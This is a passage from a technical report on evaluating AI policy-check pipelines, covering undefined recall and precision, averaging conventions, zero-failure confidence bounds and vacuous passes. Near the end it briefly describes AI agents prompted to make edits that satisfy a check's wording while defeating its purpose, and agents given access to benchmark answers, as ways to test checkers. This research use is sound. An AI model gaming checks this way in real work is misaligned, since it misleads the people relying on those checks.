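The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the joint gain. The ranker could choose only from the captions it received, and for about a fifth of the images none of its top ten was satisfactory. Better detection and better sentences gave it more to choose from. The program's designers had expected the detector to matter most, so the test changed their priorities. Paying workers for the full set of repairs cost $1,850.

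When workers corrected only the detected activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. The difference is seven images and could be chance, but the researchers found a plausible cause in individual captions. The sentence generator could not use some of the corrected words sensibly and wrote phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1%, slightly higher than correcting both objects and activities.

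A substitution test measures what a perfect stage would achieve, and a real improvement may achieve much less or even make results worse. Wu and colleagues found this in their system for detecting cars and pedestrians, which estimates distances from a pair of camera images. With true distances, one car detector's average precision (a summary of precision and recall) rose from 39.9 to 68.1. They then trained a distance model that reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Average precision fell from 39.9 to 38.8, even though they had retrained the detector on the new distances.

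The new model was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the images were far away. This is the mismatch between stage scores described earlier, because the distance model's score gave credit for accuracy that car detection did not require.

Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. One detector's average precision fell from 34.4 to 27.6, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distance estimates were better. The detector had also trained on more distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised average precision from 30.5 to 34.2, so the detector needed different training to benefit from the better estimates.

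Wu and colleagues describe further causes. The later model may be too simple to use better input, may need more training examples than it has, or may rely on mistakes in two earlier stages cancelling each other out. A company should therefore use substitution tests to decide where to look for improvements, then test the actual repair in the whole system before adopting it.

### When no intermediate output exists

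Both methods are harder to use if nobody saved the case records. A company that still has the e-mails and the same version of the parser can parse the e-mails again, though if the parser is a language model, it may not repeat its original mistakes. Some systems never produce case records, because a single model reads the e-mail and returns a decision.

Evaluators can then make the input easier to read. For the Northgate payment, they could replace the e-mail with "Amount: $12,400. Recipient: Northgate Printing. Approvers: Joan Moreau." If the model now denies the payment, it probably misread the original e-mail. If it still allows the payment, it is probably misapplying the policy. Evaluators should run each version several times, since the decision might have changed even with the same input.

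This works only if the system handles the simpler input normally. Bourne and colleagues ran a similar test on three models that read a whole page in one step. olmOCR made about a twentieth of the errors it made on full pages when it was given the true text regions one at a time, which suggests that layout was its main problem. The other two did much worse on single regions than on full pages because their developers had designed them for full pages, so the test gave little evidence about what caused their errors.

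The final output may also help show which stage caused an error. *GenIE* (Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a pipeline with a single model at extracting facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. It attributed each of the pipeline's errors to the earliest stage that failed. The pipeline's first stage missed people or things needed for 18% of the facts, and its relation stage added about 30 points of error.

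The single model had no steps to inspect, so Josifoski and colleagues matched each correct fact with the most similar one in the model's output. They counted an entity error if the relation was right but the subject or object was wrong, and a relation error if only the relation was wrong. Some facts had both errors. The two error rates added up to much less than the total. Every wrong match has at least one of these errors, so the rest may be facts that had no match in the model's output.

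The payment system could support this kind of analysis if the model had to state the amount and the approvers along with its decision. A wrong amount would suggest a reading error, and correct facts with a wrong decision would suggest a governance error. This evidence would be weaker than a saved record, because the model may state facts it did not use in its decision.

A rough diagnosis needs even less information. Bourne and colleagues tried to identify the main source of error on each page from two numbers, the recognition error on the true regions and the total error. If recognition error was at least half of the total, they blamed recognition. Otherwise, they blamed layout. This rule had an F1 of 0.91 when they excluded the two layout models that boxed whole pages. With those models included, F1 was 0.83 if the researchers accepted the models' low layout errors and 0.74 if they counted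 them as layout failures. The cut-off of one half comes from the same 49 newspaper pages, so a company would need some fully traced cases of its own to set its own cut-off.

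## Metrics that have no value when there are no violations

Recall, precision and F1 are ratios of counts, so each is an **undefined metric** when its denominator is zero. This is common in tests of policy checks because violations are rare and some batches contain none. A result of 0/0 is neither a good score nor a bad one, since the batch contained nothing for the metric to measure.

### Where the zeros come from

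Recall divides by the number of violations (TP + FN), so it is 0/0 in a batch without violations, whatever the system does. Precision divides by the number of denials (TP + FP), so it is 0/0 when the system denies nothing. F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is 0/0 only when the batch has no violations and the system denies nothing. The table shows four batches of 1,000 payment requests.

| Batch | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
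| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No violations, no denials | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/1,000 = 0 |
| No violations, 1 denial | 0/0 | 0/1 = 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 |
| No violations, 900 denials | 0/0 | 0/900 = 0 | 0/900 = 0 | 900/1,000 = 0.9 |
| 12 violations, no denials | 0/12 = 0 | 0/0 | 0/12 = 0 | 0/988 = 0 |

In a batch without violations, F1 is undefined if the system raises no false alarms and 0 if it raises any, whether 1 or 900. A nearly perfect system can therefore get the same F1 as one that stops almost every payment.

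The F1 in the bottom row depends on the formula. The count formula gives 0, but the harmonic mean of precision and recall is undefined because precision is undefined. Forman and Scholz (2010) note in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that many papers and software libraries use the count formula, so two papers could report the same result differently.

When a batch contains no violations, the false-positive rate is the most useful metric that still has a value. Its denominator is the number of compliant requests, so it is undefined only when every request is a violation. Accuracy also has a value, but it is just 1 minus the false-positive rate. Negative predictive value, the share of allowed requests that comply, is always 1 if the system allows any requests, so it is defined but uninformative. The parsing scores do not depend on violations and keep their usual meaning.

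A low false-positive rate does not show that the policy check can catch a violation, because a system that allows everything has a rate of 0.

### Twelve violations that never reached the check

When a system is evaluated in stages, a metric for one stage can be undefined even if the batch contains violations. Suppose 12 of 1,000 requests are violations, and all 12 are scanned invoices that the parser cannot read. The parser also fails on 38 compliant requests, and the system pays unread requests by default. The policy check receives the other 950 requests, all compliant, and denies 19 of them. Its recall on violations is undefined because it received none.

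| | Violations | Compliant requests | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole system, all requests | 12 | 988 | 0/12 = 0 | 19/988 ≈ 0.019 |
| Policy check, parsed requests | 0 | 950 | 0/0 | 19/950 = 0.020 |

The end-to-end recall of 0 is a real measurement, because the pipeline sent 12 payments that the policy forbids. But the check's recall on parsed requests has no value, since none of the parsed requests it received violated the policy.

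If a report gave the check's recall as 0%, a reader would conclude that the check had examined the 12 violations and missed them all. The finance director might then rewrite a rule that works, and the next unreadable invoice would still go through.

Printing 100% would direct attention to the parser, but the reader would also conclude that the rule had caught every violation it received, and might expect a better parser to raise end-to-end recall to 100%. If a programmer had set the threshold at 100,000 instead of 10,000, and the 12 payments were all below 100,000, the rule would still miss all 12 with a better parser.

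A reference-input test can supply the missing value if people can read the scans. Annotators fill in the 12 records by hand and the policy check runs on them, so recall has a denominator of 12. The report should list this result separately from the 0/0, because it measures how the check handles correct records, while the 0/0 comes from the requests that actually reached the check.

When evaluators calculate a rate only over the cases that pass an earlier stage, the rate has no value if no cases pass. In the Policy Central study, for example, the confirm step's rate would have been 0/0 if the screen had passed no pairs. The formula for end-to-end accuracy has a similar problem because c, the share of correct decisions on incorrect records, has no value when every record is correct.

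### Averaging over an undefined value

Companies often break results down by month, department or policy, and each further split makes a group with no violations more likely. If 12 violations fell at random into ten equal batches, about three batches would have none on average, and the chance of at least one such batch would be over 99%.

Evaluators then have to decide how to treat a group with no violations. Suppose a company has three policies. The system catches 90 of 100 violations of the payment policy and 8 of 10 violations of the travel policy, and nobody violates the gifts policy. Recall is 0.9 for payment, 0.8 for travel and undefined for gifts.

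| Treatment of the undefined recall | Calculation | Average recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitute 0 | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 | 0.57 |
| Substitute 1 | (0.9 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 | 0.90 |
| Skip it | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 | 0.85 |
| Mark it as undefined | None | Undefined |

Substituting 0 pulls the average below both measured recalls, although the system missed no violation of the gifts policy. Substituting 1 credits the company with perfect recall on a policy that nobody tested. Skipping the policy gives a correct average for the other two, but a reader who sees only "average recall: 0.85" will probably assume it covers all three. Marking the average as undefined avoids these errors but omits the two valid measurements, unless the report also lists the recall for each policy.

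Software defaults often determine this choice without the evaluator noticing. In version 1.3 (2023) of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, the functions for precision, recall and F1 return 0 for an undefined result by default and issue a warning. The `zero_division` setting lets users choose 1 or NaN ("not a number", a marker for a missing result) instead. If they choose NaN, the average depends on the library that computes it. The data-analysis library pandas skips NaN by default when it averages a column, while NumPy's `mean` function returns NaN if any value is NaN. An evaluator could therefore get 0.57, 0.85 or no average from the same three policies. Defaults also change between versions, so a report should give the version and the setting.

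#### Who caused the zero

Whether it is fair to skip an undefined score depends on why the denominator is zero. If nobody violated the gifts policy, recall is undefined for every system, so skipping that policy removes the same cases for all of them. But precision is undefined when a system denies nothing. A system that denied nothing in difficult batches would have those batches dropped from its average, while a system that raised false alarms in them would have its low scores counted.

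In a multi-stage pipeline, the parser can also cause an undefined recall. If it loses every violation, the policy check's recall is 0/0. If it reads one of the 12 scans, only one violation reaches the check, so recall is either 0 or 1. A rule that skips undefined values could therefore treat two pipelines with the same policy check very differently.

When lower scores are better, substituting 0 for an undefined value rewards systems that produce one. For example, the share of denials that are false alarms is 0/0 for a system that denies nothing, and scoring this as 0 would give that system a perfect score. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) describes this problem and instead assigns undefined cases a constant chosen so that an undefined result is always a disadvantage.

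Other researchers also choose a deliberately unfavourable value. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) describes a comparison of prediction models in which some models made the same prediction for every case, so one performance measure could not be computed. The researchers replaced the missing results with the largest value observed under the same condition, as a conservative estimate. According to the review, undefined metrics probably often go unreported because researchers switch to a different metric.

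### Why pooling the counts works better

Forman and Scholz studied this problem in cross-validation, which divides a dataset into equal parts, or folds, and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. In one of their examples, a classifier searched 1,504 news texts for a rare topic, which 16 of them covered. Each of the four folds contained four of these positives, and the classifier raised no false alarms.

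| Fold | Positives found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 of 4 | Undefined | 0% | 0% or undefined |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average F1 is 67% if fold 2 counts as 0 and 89% if it is skipped. Adding up the counts from all four folds before calculating F1 gives 10 true positives and 6 false negatives, so F1 is 20/26, or 77%. Some researchers average precision and recall separately and calculate F1 from the two averages, which gives 68% with zeros and 91% with the fold skipped. The same predictions therefore have five possible F1 scores, from 67% to 91%.

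Skipping inflates the score because it removes the fold on which the classifier did worst. The reason that substituting 0 makes the score too low is less obvious, since 0 is what the count formula gives for fold 2. Forman and Scholz trace the bias to the shape of F1, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. In a fold with four positives and no false alarms, F1 changes as follows:

| Positives found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
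| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Suppose a classifier finds one positive in one fold and three in another, which is half of all the positives, and makes no false positives. Its F1 from pooled counts is 8/12, or 0.67. The average of the two folds' F1 scores is only 0.63, because the worse fold is further below 0.67 than the better fold is above it. No metric is undefined in this example, but the effect is largest when the classifier finds almost no positives, which is also when precision can be undefined.

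To measure the bias, Forman and Scholz simulated a million ten-fold tests, each on 1,000 cases, using a classifier whose true F1 was fixed in advance. When 1% of cases were positive, substituting 0 made scores too low, and skipping folds made them too high. Pooling was almost unbiased because the totals across folds are rarely close to zero. They warn that averaging with zeros penalises classifiers that sometimes flag nothing in a fold, which could lead researchers to prefer methods that raise more false alarms.

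Pooling can change the result even when every fold has a defined score. In another of their examples, two of the four folds contained 18 of the 19 false alarms. Pooling gave an F1 of 58%, averaging the folds' F1 scores gave 69%, and averaging precision and recall separately before computing F1 gave 73%. In version 3.6.1 of the machine-learning software WEKA, the Explorer interface pooled the counts and the Experimenter interface averaged the folds, so researchers could get either of the two lower figures depending on which interface they used.

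Forman and Scholz defend 0 as the natural value for F1 when precision or recall is undefined, because F1 approaches 0 near such points. That is reasonable for fold 2, where the classifier missed four positives, but it doesn't justify using 0 for a batch with no violations and no denials. Adding one violation to that batch would give an F1 of 1 if the system caught it and 0 if it didn't, so the batch provides no reason to prefer either value.

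#### What pooling cannot repair

Pooling works when some groups have violations and others do not. If no group has any, the pooled metric is still 0/0. This could persist for years in a case like the 12 unread invoices. If all of a company's violations arrive as scans and the parser fails on every scan, the policy check's recall on parsed requests will be undefined in every monthly batch and in the total.

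Pooling also assumes that the groups measure the same thing. This is usually true of folds, which are random parts of one dataset. But the three company policies contain different rules. Pooling them gives a recall of 98/110, or 0.89. The payment policy accounts for 100 of the 110 violations, so the pooled recall would hardly change if the travel rule stopped working, and it doesn't measure how well the gifts rule works.

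The advice applies to counts of decisions, not to every measure. The area under the ROC curve, for example, measures how well a system's scores rank positives above negatives. Forman and Scholz recommend calculating it for each fold and averaging, because a score of 0.7 from one trained classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. It is also undefined in a fold without positives, so evaluators should spread positives evenly across folds where they can.

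### Rules in recent benchmarks

Three benchmark papers from 2026 explain their rules for handling undefined or missing values. Their tables show how hard such rules are to follow consistently and what they leave out.

#### AbstRAG: a rule and its tables

*AbstRAG* (Xu, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a document for the passages needed to answer a query. One of its test sets, SciFact, has 323 scientific claims, and the system must find sentences that support or refute each one. No such sentence exists for 114 of the claims. The paper's written policy is to exclude these claims from the retrieval metrics, record the resulting denominator and never substitute zeros, averages or other values.

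The results seem to follow different rules for claims without evidence. Sufficiency is the share of claims for which the top results contain all the required evidence, and the paper's definition counts a claim without evidence as satisfied. The reported score for the top five results is 87.0%, or 281 of 323 claims. If 114 of those 281 are claims without evidence, the top five contain all the required evidence for 167 of the other 209 claims, or 80%.

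Another measure is higher when the right sentences are near the top of the list. The system scores 86.4 on supported claims and 85.7 on refuted ones, but 55.7 overall. Counting the remaining 114 claims as 0 gives almost exactly 55.7, while excluding them would give about 86.2. The same 114 claims therefore appear to lower this score and raise the previous one.

If Xu and colleagues treated every system this way, each system receives the same fixed contribution from those claims, so the ranking is unaffected, but the differences between systems are about a third smaller than they would be on the 209 claims with evidence. A reader who compared the 55.7 with a result from another paper that followed the written policy would be badly misled.

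#### WebCoderBench: exclusions that differ by model

In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to build web pages for 1,572 user requests and scored the pages on 24 measures. Some measures don't apply to every page, such as icon consistency on a page without icons. The researchers excluded these pages because a score of 0 would distort the averages. They also excluded pages on which the scoring software failed, for example by timing out.

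Adding a constant to a denominator to avoid division by zero can give a perfect score to a page with nothing to measure. For example, the formula for the share of working links to images and other resources adds 1 to its denominator, so a page with no resources would score 100 out of 100. Excluding such pages is better.

Liu and colleagues publish the number of excluded pages for each model and measure, so readers can see how much evidence is behind each score. GPT-4o's icon consistency score is based on only four pages, while GPT-5-High's is based on 195. Icon consistency has the same weight in both models' overall scores, regardless of how many pages it covers.

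The counts also show whether zeros come from the test or from the model. For agreement with the user's visual requirements, each of the 12 language models has between 485 and 487 missing pages, presumably because about 485 requests contain no visual requirements. For layout consistency, the number of missing pages ranges from 505 for GLM-4.5 to 1,236 for GPT-4o. The paper justifies the exclusions partly by claiming that their number does not differ greatly between models, which is true for visual requirements but not for layout.

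#### SWE-Prometheus: no room for improvement

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prometheus*, tested how well AI coding agents improve the upkeep of software projects, including their tests, documentation and security. They score each of six areas from 1 to 5 before and after the agent's work, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

(score after − score before) / (5 − score before)

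An agent that raises an area from 3 to 4 gets 1/2. If an area starts at 5, the denominator is 0, so the benchmark assigns no improvement score but still checks whether the agent made the area worse. The average covers only areas with a defined score, and the researchers report how many areas contributed, because an average over two areas is weaker evidence than the same average over six.

The researchers also check whether an agent has broken the software. Six of the 60 projects have no usable check, so they report the breakage rate for those as "n/a". Three others have a check too weak to detect faults, and their reported rate is 0%. The researchers warn that this 0% does not mean the agents' changes were safer. A reader who skips the warning could easily mistake the 0% for a good result, but would at least wonder about an "n/a".

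An earlier version of their software counted the six projects without a check as broken because it tried to apply a test file that did not exist and recorded the resulting error as a failure. After the correction, the affected models' breakage rates fell from 15–17% to 6–7%. The payment system could have the same fault if its scoring program treated "no violations to check" as "all violations missed".

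### When software needs a number

The main argument for substituting a fixed value is that automated comparison needs a number. A leaderboard has to sort its entries, and a threshold search has to compare settings. Choosing a convention in advance also prevents a team from picking the most flattering one after seeing the results.

Leaving NaN in the data can be dangerous too, because in standard computer arithmetic every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. Suppose a company automatically releases a new version of its policy check if recall is high enough. If recall is undefined, a script that blocks the release when recall is below 0.95 would allow it, while a script that permits the release only when recall is at least 0.95 would block it. The two scripts give the same result for every real number, just as the forbid and permit versions of the Cedar rule do for every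 complete record.

The number substituted for a missing score can change how systems rank. When Wu and colleagues average an agent's scores, they leave out the projects it broke, then recompute the average with those projects counted as 0, −1 or −3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which broke nothing, ranks ninth of ten models when broken projects are left out and second when they count as −3. Kimi-K3 ranks first under all three substitutes, so its position doesn't depend on which is used. An undefined recall is missing for a different reason, but computing the results with 0 and then with 1 in its place likewise shows whether a conclusion depends on the substitute.

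Software can also store a number and a reason together. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that predict scenes involving hands, distinguishes a measured zero from a missing prediction, missing reference data, an inapplicable measure, an unfinished annotation and a software error. When it exports missing scores as 0, it keeps the reason beside each 0 and leaves inapplicable measures empty. The overall score is undefined if any category has no applicable measure.

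A ratio of 0/0 may also need a different label from a ratio such as 500/0. *Deterministic Preprocessing and Interpretable Fuzzy Banding for Cost-per-Student Reporting from Extracted Records* (2026) prints a cost per student of 0.0 with the label "No activity" when a school programme has no costs and no students. If there are costs but no students, it leaves the cell blank so that someone can investigate. Recall can never be 500/0, because the violations a system catches are among the violations that exist, so a scoring program that produced such a value would have the wrong counts.

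For the batch with 12 unread violations, the payment system's report could look like this:

| Measure | Counts | Value | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end recall | 0/12 | 0 | Measured |
| Policy check's recall on parsed requests | 0/0 | None | All 12 violations were unparsed |
| Policy check's precision on parsed requests | 0/19 | 0 | Measured, but 0 is the only possible value without violations |
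| Policy check's false-positive rate on parsed requests | 19/950 | 0.02 | Measured |

A release script can read the status column before comparing any values, and send the decision to a person if a required measure has no value. Similarly, the software for choosing language models in *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) does not compare results from different test conditions. A leaderboard can likewise rank systems only on the cases where all of them have a defined score, and state how many cases remain.

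## What can be concluded from few or no violations

If a test of the payment system records no missed violations, the data may have contained no violations, the system may have caught every one, or it may have flagged nothing and nobody checked what it allowed.

| Result | Example | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No violations in the data | Annotators label 1,000 requests and find that all of them comply | A false-positive rate and an upper limit on how common violations are, but nothing about missed violations |
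| Violations present, none missed | The system denies all 12 violations that annotators found | An upper limit on the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall |
| No violations flagged | The system allows all 1,000 requests, and nobody labels them | Almost nothing, unless the system's recall is known from another test |

When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A company could ask similar questions about a month without flagged payments.

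### Limits on the miss rate

If a system misses a share m of violations, its chance of catching n violations in a row is (1 − m)^n. With a miss rate of 45%, it would still catch five out of five about 5% of the time. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for m gives the one-sided 95% confidence limit on the miss rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a quick estimate, 3/n is close enough when n is above about 30. This "rule of three" works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In one of their examples, 167 patients had no adverse events, but the risk could still be as high as 1.8%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when colleagues report no complications.

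| Violations, all caught | Exact limit on the miss rate | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None: any rate from 0 to 100% is possible | Undefined |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% |

A claim that recall is above 95% therefore needs at least 59 violations, all of them caught, or 93 if the system misses one. A company that wants 99% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01, and would then need 90 violations without a miss. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this more flexible approach over the rule of three.

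The n in the formula is the number of violations. If 1,000 requests include five violations and the system catches all five, the miss rate could still be 45%. Dividing 3 by 1,000 gives 0.3%, which is an upper limit on the share of all requests that are missed violations. That share is small mainly because violations are rare.

The same formula gives an upper limit on prevalence. If annotators find no violations in a random sample of 1,000 requests, violations make up less than 0.3% of requests, with 95% confidence. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many records of AI agents' work a reviewer must read to rule out a flaw that affects 5% of them, allowing for flaws the reviewer overlooks. A reviewer who notices every flaw needs about 59 clean records, and one who notices half needs about 119.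 By the same reasoning, if the payment system flags none of 1,000 requests and has a known recall of 0.80, prevalence is below about 0.37%.

#### What the limit assumes

The formula treats each test e-mail as a separate trial. Sixty test e-mails written from 12 templates, five from each, may provide much less evidence than 60 unrelated ones. If the system always handles e-mails from the same template alike, the test has only 12 trials, and the limit is 22% instead of 5%.

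For less extreme situations, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, divides the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With five e-mails per template and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 e-mails count as about 20, which gives a limit of 14%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the published interval with a statistical model of the groups.

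Some evaluators use resampling instead. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in scientific papers, draws whole papers at random thousands of times and recalculates recall each time. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) does the same with families of related cases. This works well when a system has missed something, but if it has missed nothing, every draw has a recall of 1.00, so the interval has no width.

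The limit should also not be used as a forecast. A company that expects 20 violations next year and has seen the system catch five out of five should not budget for nine missed payments. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious limits can backfire in later calculations and recommends combining the data with existing knowledge. After five catches and no misses, two common formulas that try to assume nothing in advance give different expected miss rates, 14% and 8%, so experience with similar systems would be worth using.

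*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining separate limits gives an overly pessimistic result. Suppose the parser reads 59 violations correctly and the policy check catches 59 others when given correct records. These results support a success rate of at least 95% for each stage, and multiplying the two limits gives 90% for the pipeline. If the stages' true success rates are a and b, however, the chance that both tests show no errors is (a·b)^59. The tests therefore support a value of a·b above 95%, provided that violations that are hard to parse are no harder than others for the policy check to catch.

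### Five denials in a data-access study

*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that decides who may use a company's data. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each request with the written policies and decides to approve it, deny it or approve it with conditions. Ten fixed rules, called gates, can force a denial, for example when a request states no purpose. The abstract reports a recall of 1.00 on denials.

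Of the 14 test cases, only five called for a denial, while four called for approval and five for conditions. Perfect recall therefore means five out of five, and a miss rate of up to 45% is still possible. The researchers report a 95% interval for recall of 0.57 to 1.00, using the Wilson formula, which is somewhat optimistic here. An exact two-sided interval would start at 0.48.

Without the gates, the model denied two of the five requests and approved the other three with conditions. Three gates, covering requests with no purpose, no financial clearance and no data-sharing agreement, changed those three approvals to denials. The other seven gates changed no decisions, so the test provides no evidence that they work. The researchers ran each case five times, but the 25 decisions don't count as 25 separate violations because they concern the same five requests.

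The paper's false approval rate is harder to interpret. Al Mandalawi and colleagues define a false approval as approving a request that should be denied, and report that the gates cut the rate from 3/5 to 0/5. However, their decision table shows no outright approvals among these five requests even before the gates, so the 3/5 must count conditional approvals. The system's one wrong outright approval was of a request that needed conditions, and it remains in the table after the gates.

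The researchers plan to expand the test to 40–60 cases. With the same mix, 60 cases would include about 21 denials, and finding no violations would lower the limit only to 13%. Reaching 59 denials would take about 165 cases with that mix, or fewer if denials made up a larger share.

### Adding violations to the test

Random sampling finds violations slowly. If 1% of payments break the policy, annotators have to read about 5,900 requests to find 59 violations. Evaluators can get violations faster from other sources, but each source has its own bias.

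| Source | Example | Likely bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real requests of a kind that often breaks the policy | Large payments that an auditor has questioned | Leaves out violations that nobody suspects |
| Compliant requests, altered | A real e-mail with one approval deleted | Repeats the few kinds of change that the editor thought of |
| Cases written by hand | An e-mail in which a colleague approves only half the amount | Often clearer than real e-mails, and limited by the author's imagination |

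Kaur notes that a clean result on one mix of cases does not limit how many failures another mix could have, unless some assumption links the two. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each source.

#### Sampling where violations are likely

Choosing which cases to label by the system's flags can inflate measured recall. In the batch at the start of this report, the payment system denied 125 of 1,000 requests, including 80 of the 100 violations. Suppose evaluators label all 125 denied requests and a random 175 of the 875 allowed ones. They would find 80 violations among the denied requests and about four among the allowed ones, for an apparent recall of 80/84, or 0.95. But each of the 175 stands for five allowed requests, so the four violations stand for 20, and the corrected recall is 80/100, or 0.80.

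Mohl and colleagues needed this correction when they tested AI scanners that look for flaws in benchmarks. People checked similar numbers of flagged and unflagged records. One scanner, which looked for tasks with unclear answer formats, had flagged 14 of the 20 flawed records in that sample, a recall of 0.70. After weighting, its recall was 0.25, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.51. The researchers had hoped for about 100 confirmed flaws to measure recall well, but struggled to find that many even with this sampling.

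#### Altering and writing cases

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) show how misleading altered cases can be. They tested automated checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task, such as completing a privacy policy. They took correct work, emptied the files or filled them with blank space or filler text, and ran 57 checks on the results. After they repaired the defects this exposed, the checks accepted none of 171 damaged files. By the formula, this limits the miss rate to 1.7%.

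They then damaged files in new ways without changing the checks, such as by keeping a document's headings and deleting the text beneath them. The checks wrongly accepted 14 of 60 files, or 23%. The limit of 1.7% held only for the kinds of damage used to guide the repairs.

Some alterations don't create a violation. Bhardwaj and colleagues initially counted 21 wrong acceptances among 67 files, but seven of those files still met their requirements. One requirement prohibited fixed delays in a program's tests, and deleting the tests' contents also removed the delays. In the payment system, an $8,000 request with two approvers remains compliant after one is deleted. Annotators therefore have to label every altered case again.

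People who write new cases should know the policy but not the code that checks it. Otherwise, they may write only violations that the code already handles. Bhardwaj and colleagues told five AI agents the purpose of each task but withheld the check, and asked for edits that met the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose. The 38 edits exposed 16 defects. In one type of edit, the agent kept the heading of a contract clause but reversed the obligation under it.

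Realistic examples of cheating are also hard to create. Mohl and colleagues gave AI agents access to the answers, but the agents often did the work honestly anyway. When the researchers told agents to reveal their access, the scanners almost always detected it, but the behaviour was much less realistic.

#### Starting from the raw case

Added violations test the parser only if they enter the system as raw cases. An evaluator who deletes an approver from a case record tests only the policy check. To test both stages, the evaluator should delete the approval from the e-mail and update the reference record to match. If real violations usually arrive as scanned invoices, the added ones should be scans too.

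The losses before the policy check can be large. In the Policy Central study, Baker and colleagues found that 67 pairs were lost to ingestion faults. They would have missed these losses if they had given every pair directly to the models. Violations that the system fails to process must also stay in the count. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* counts a known positive as a miss if the model provider returns an error.

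### Precision at the real prevalence

A test set with many added violations gives a precision that the system will not reach in use. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend directly on the mix of cases, so evaluators can use them to calculate precision for any prevalence p:

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a system with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 that handles 10,000 requests.

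| Prevalence | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 0.02 |

If half the test cases are violations, 95% of the system's denials are correct. If only 1% are violations, the same system denies more than five legitimate payments for each violation it catches.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* summarises performance with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. J is 0.85 in every row of the table, so it suits comparisons between systems tested on different mixes, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the finance office will have to handle.

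The correction also needs a good estimate of the false-positive rate, which a test set of mostly violations may not provide. Suppose a system raises no false alarms on 100 compliant requests. Its precision in the test is 1.00, but its false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. With a recall of 0.90 and a prevalence of 1%, its precision in use could then be as low as 0.24.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test. If the added violations are easier to catch than real ones, recall will be lower in use, and so will precision.

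### Rules that nothing triggers

A test can find no violations of a rule because the rule's condition never arises. Suppose payments over $50,000 need three approvers and the largest payment in the test is $30,000. The system makes no mistakes under this rule, and would make none if the rule were missing.

Researchers in formal verification, who use software to check hardware and program designs against stated properties, call this a **vacuous pass**. A standard example is a design that never produces a request, which satisfies the property that every request is eventually acknowledged. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites an earlier report by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem. "Always" may be too strong, since *Vacuity in practice*, by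 Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, refers to studies in which the people checking the designs did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found vacuous passes in checks that had already been reviewed. One check was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched documents for citations to the law reports on a reference list, then verified each one it found. An invented citation to a report not on the list never matched the search, so the check found nothing to verify and passed the document. Another check approved an empty set of accounts because zero debits equal zero credits.

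The same fault affected their measurements. In an early run, 84 of 233 altered files produced a message that the check could not run. These files dropped out of the count, and the rate of wrong acceptances among the rest looked perfect. They now treat a missing verdict as a failure of the test, and they report wrong rejections as "not measured" instead of 0 when a set contains no correct work.

The remedy for a policy check is to count how often each rule was triggered. Evaluators should count both the requests that meet the rule's condition according to the reference records and those on which the rule was triggered in the system. For 1,000 payment requests, the counts might be:

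| Rule | Condition met in reference records | Rule triggered in the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
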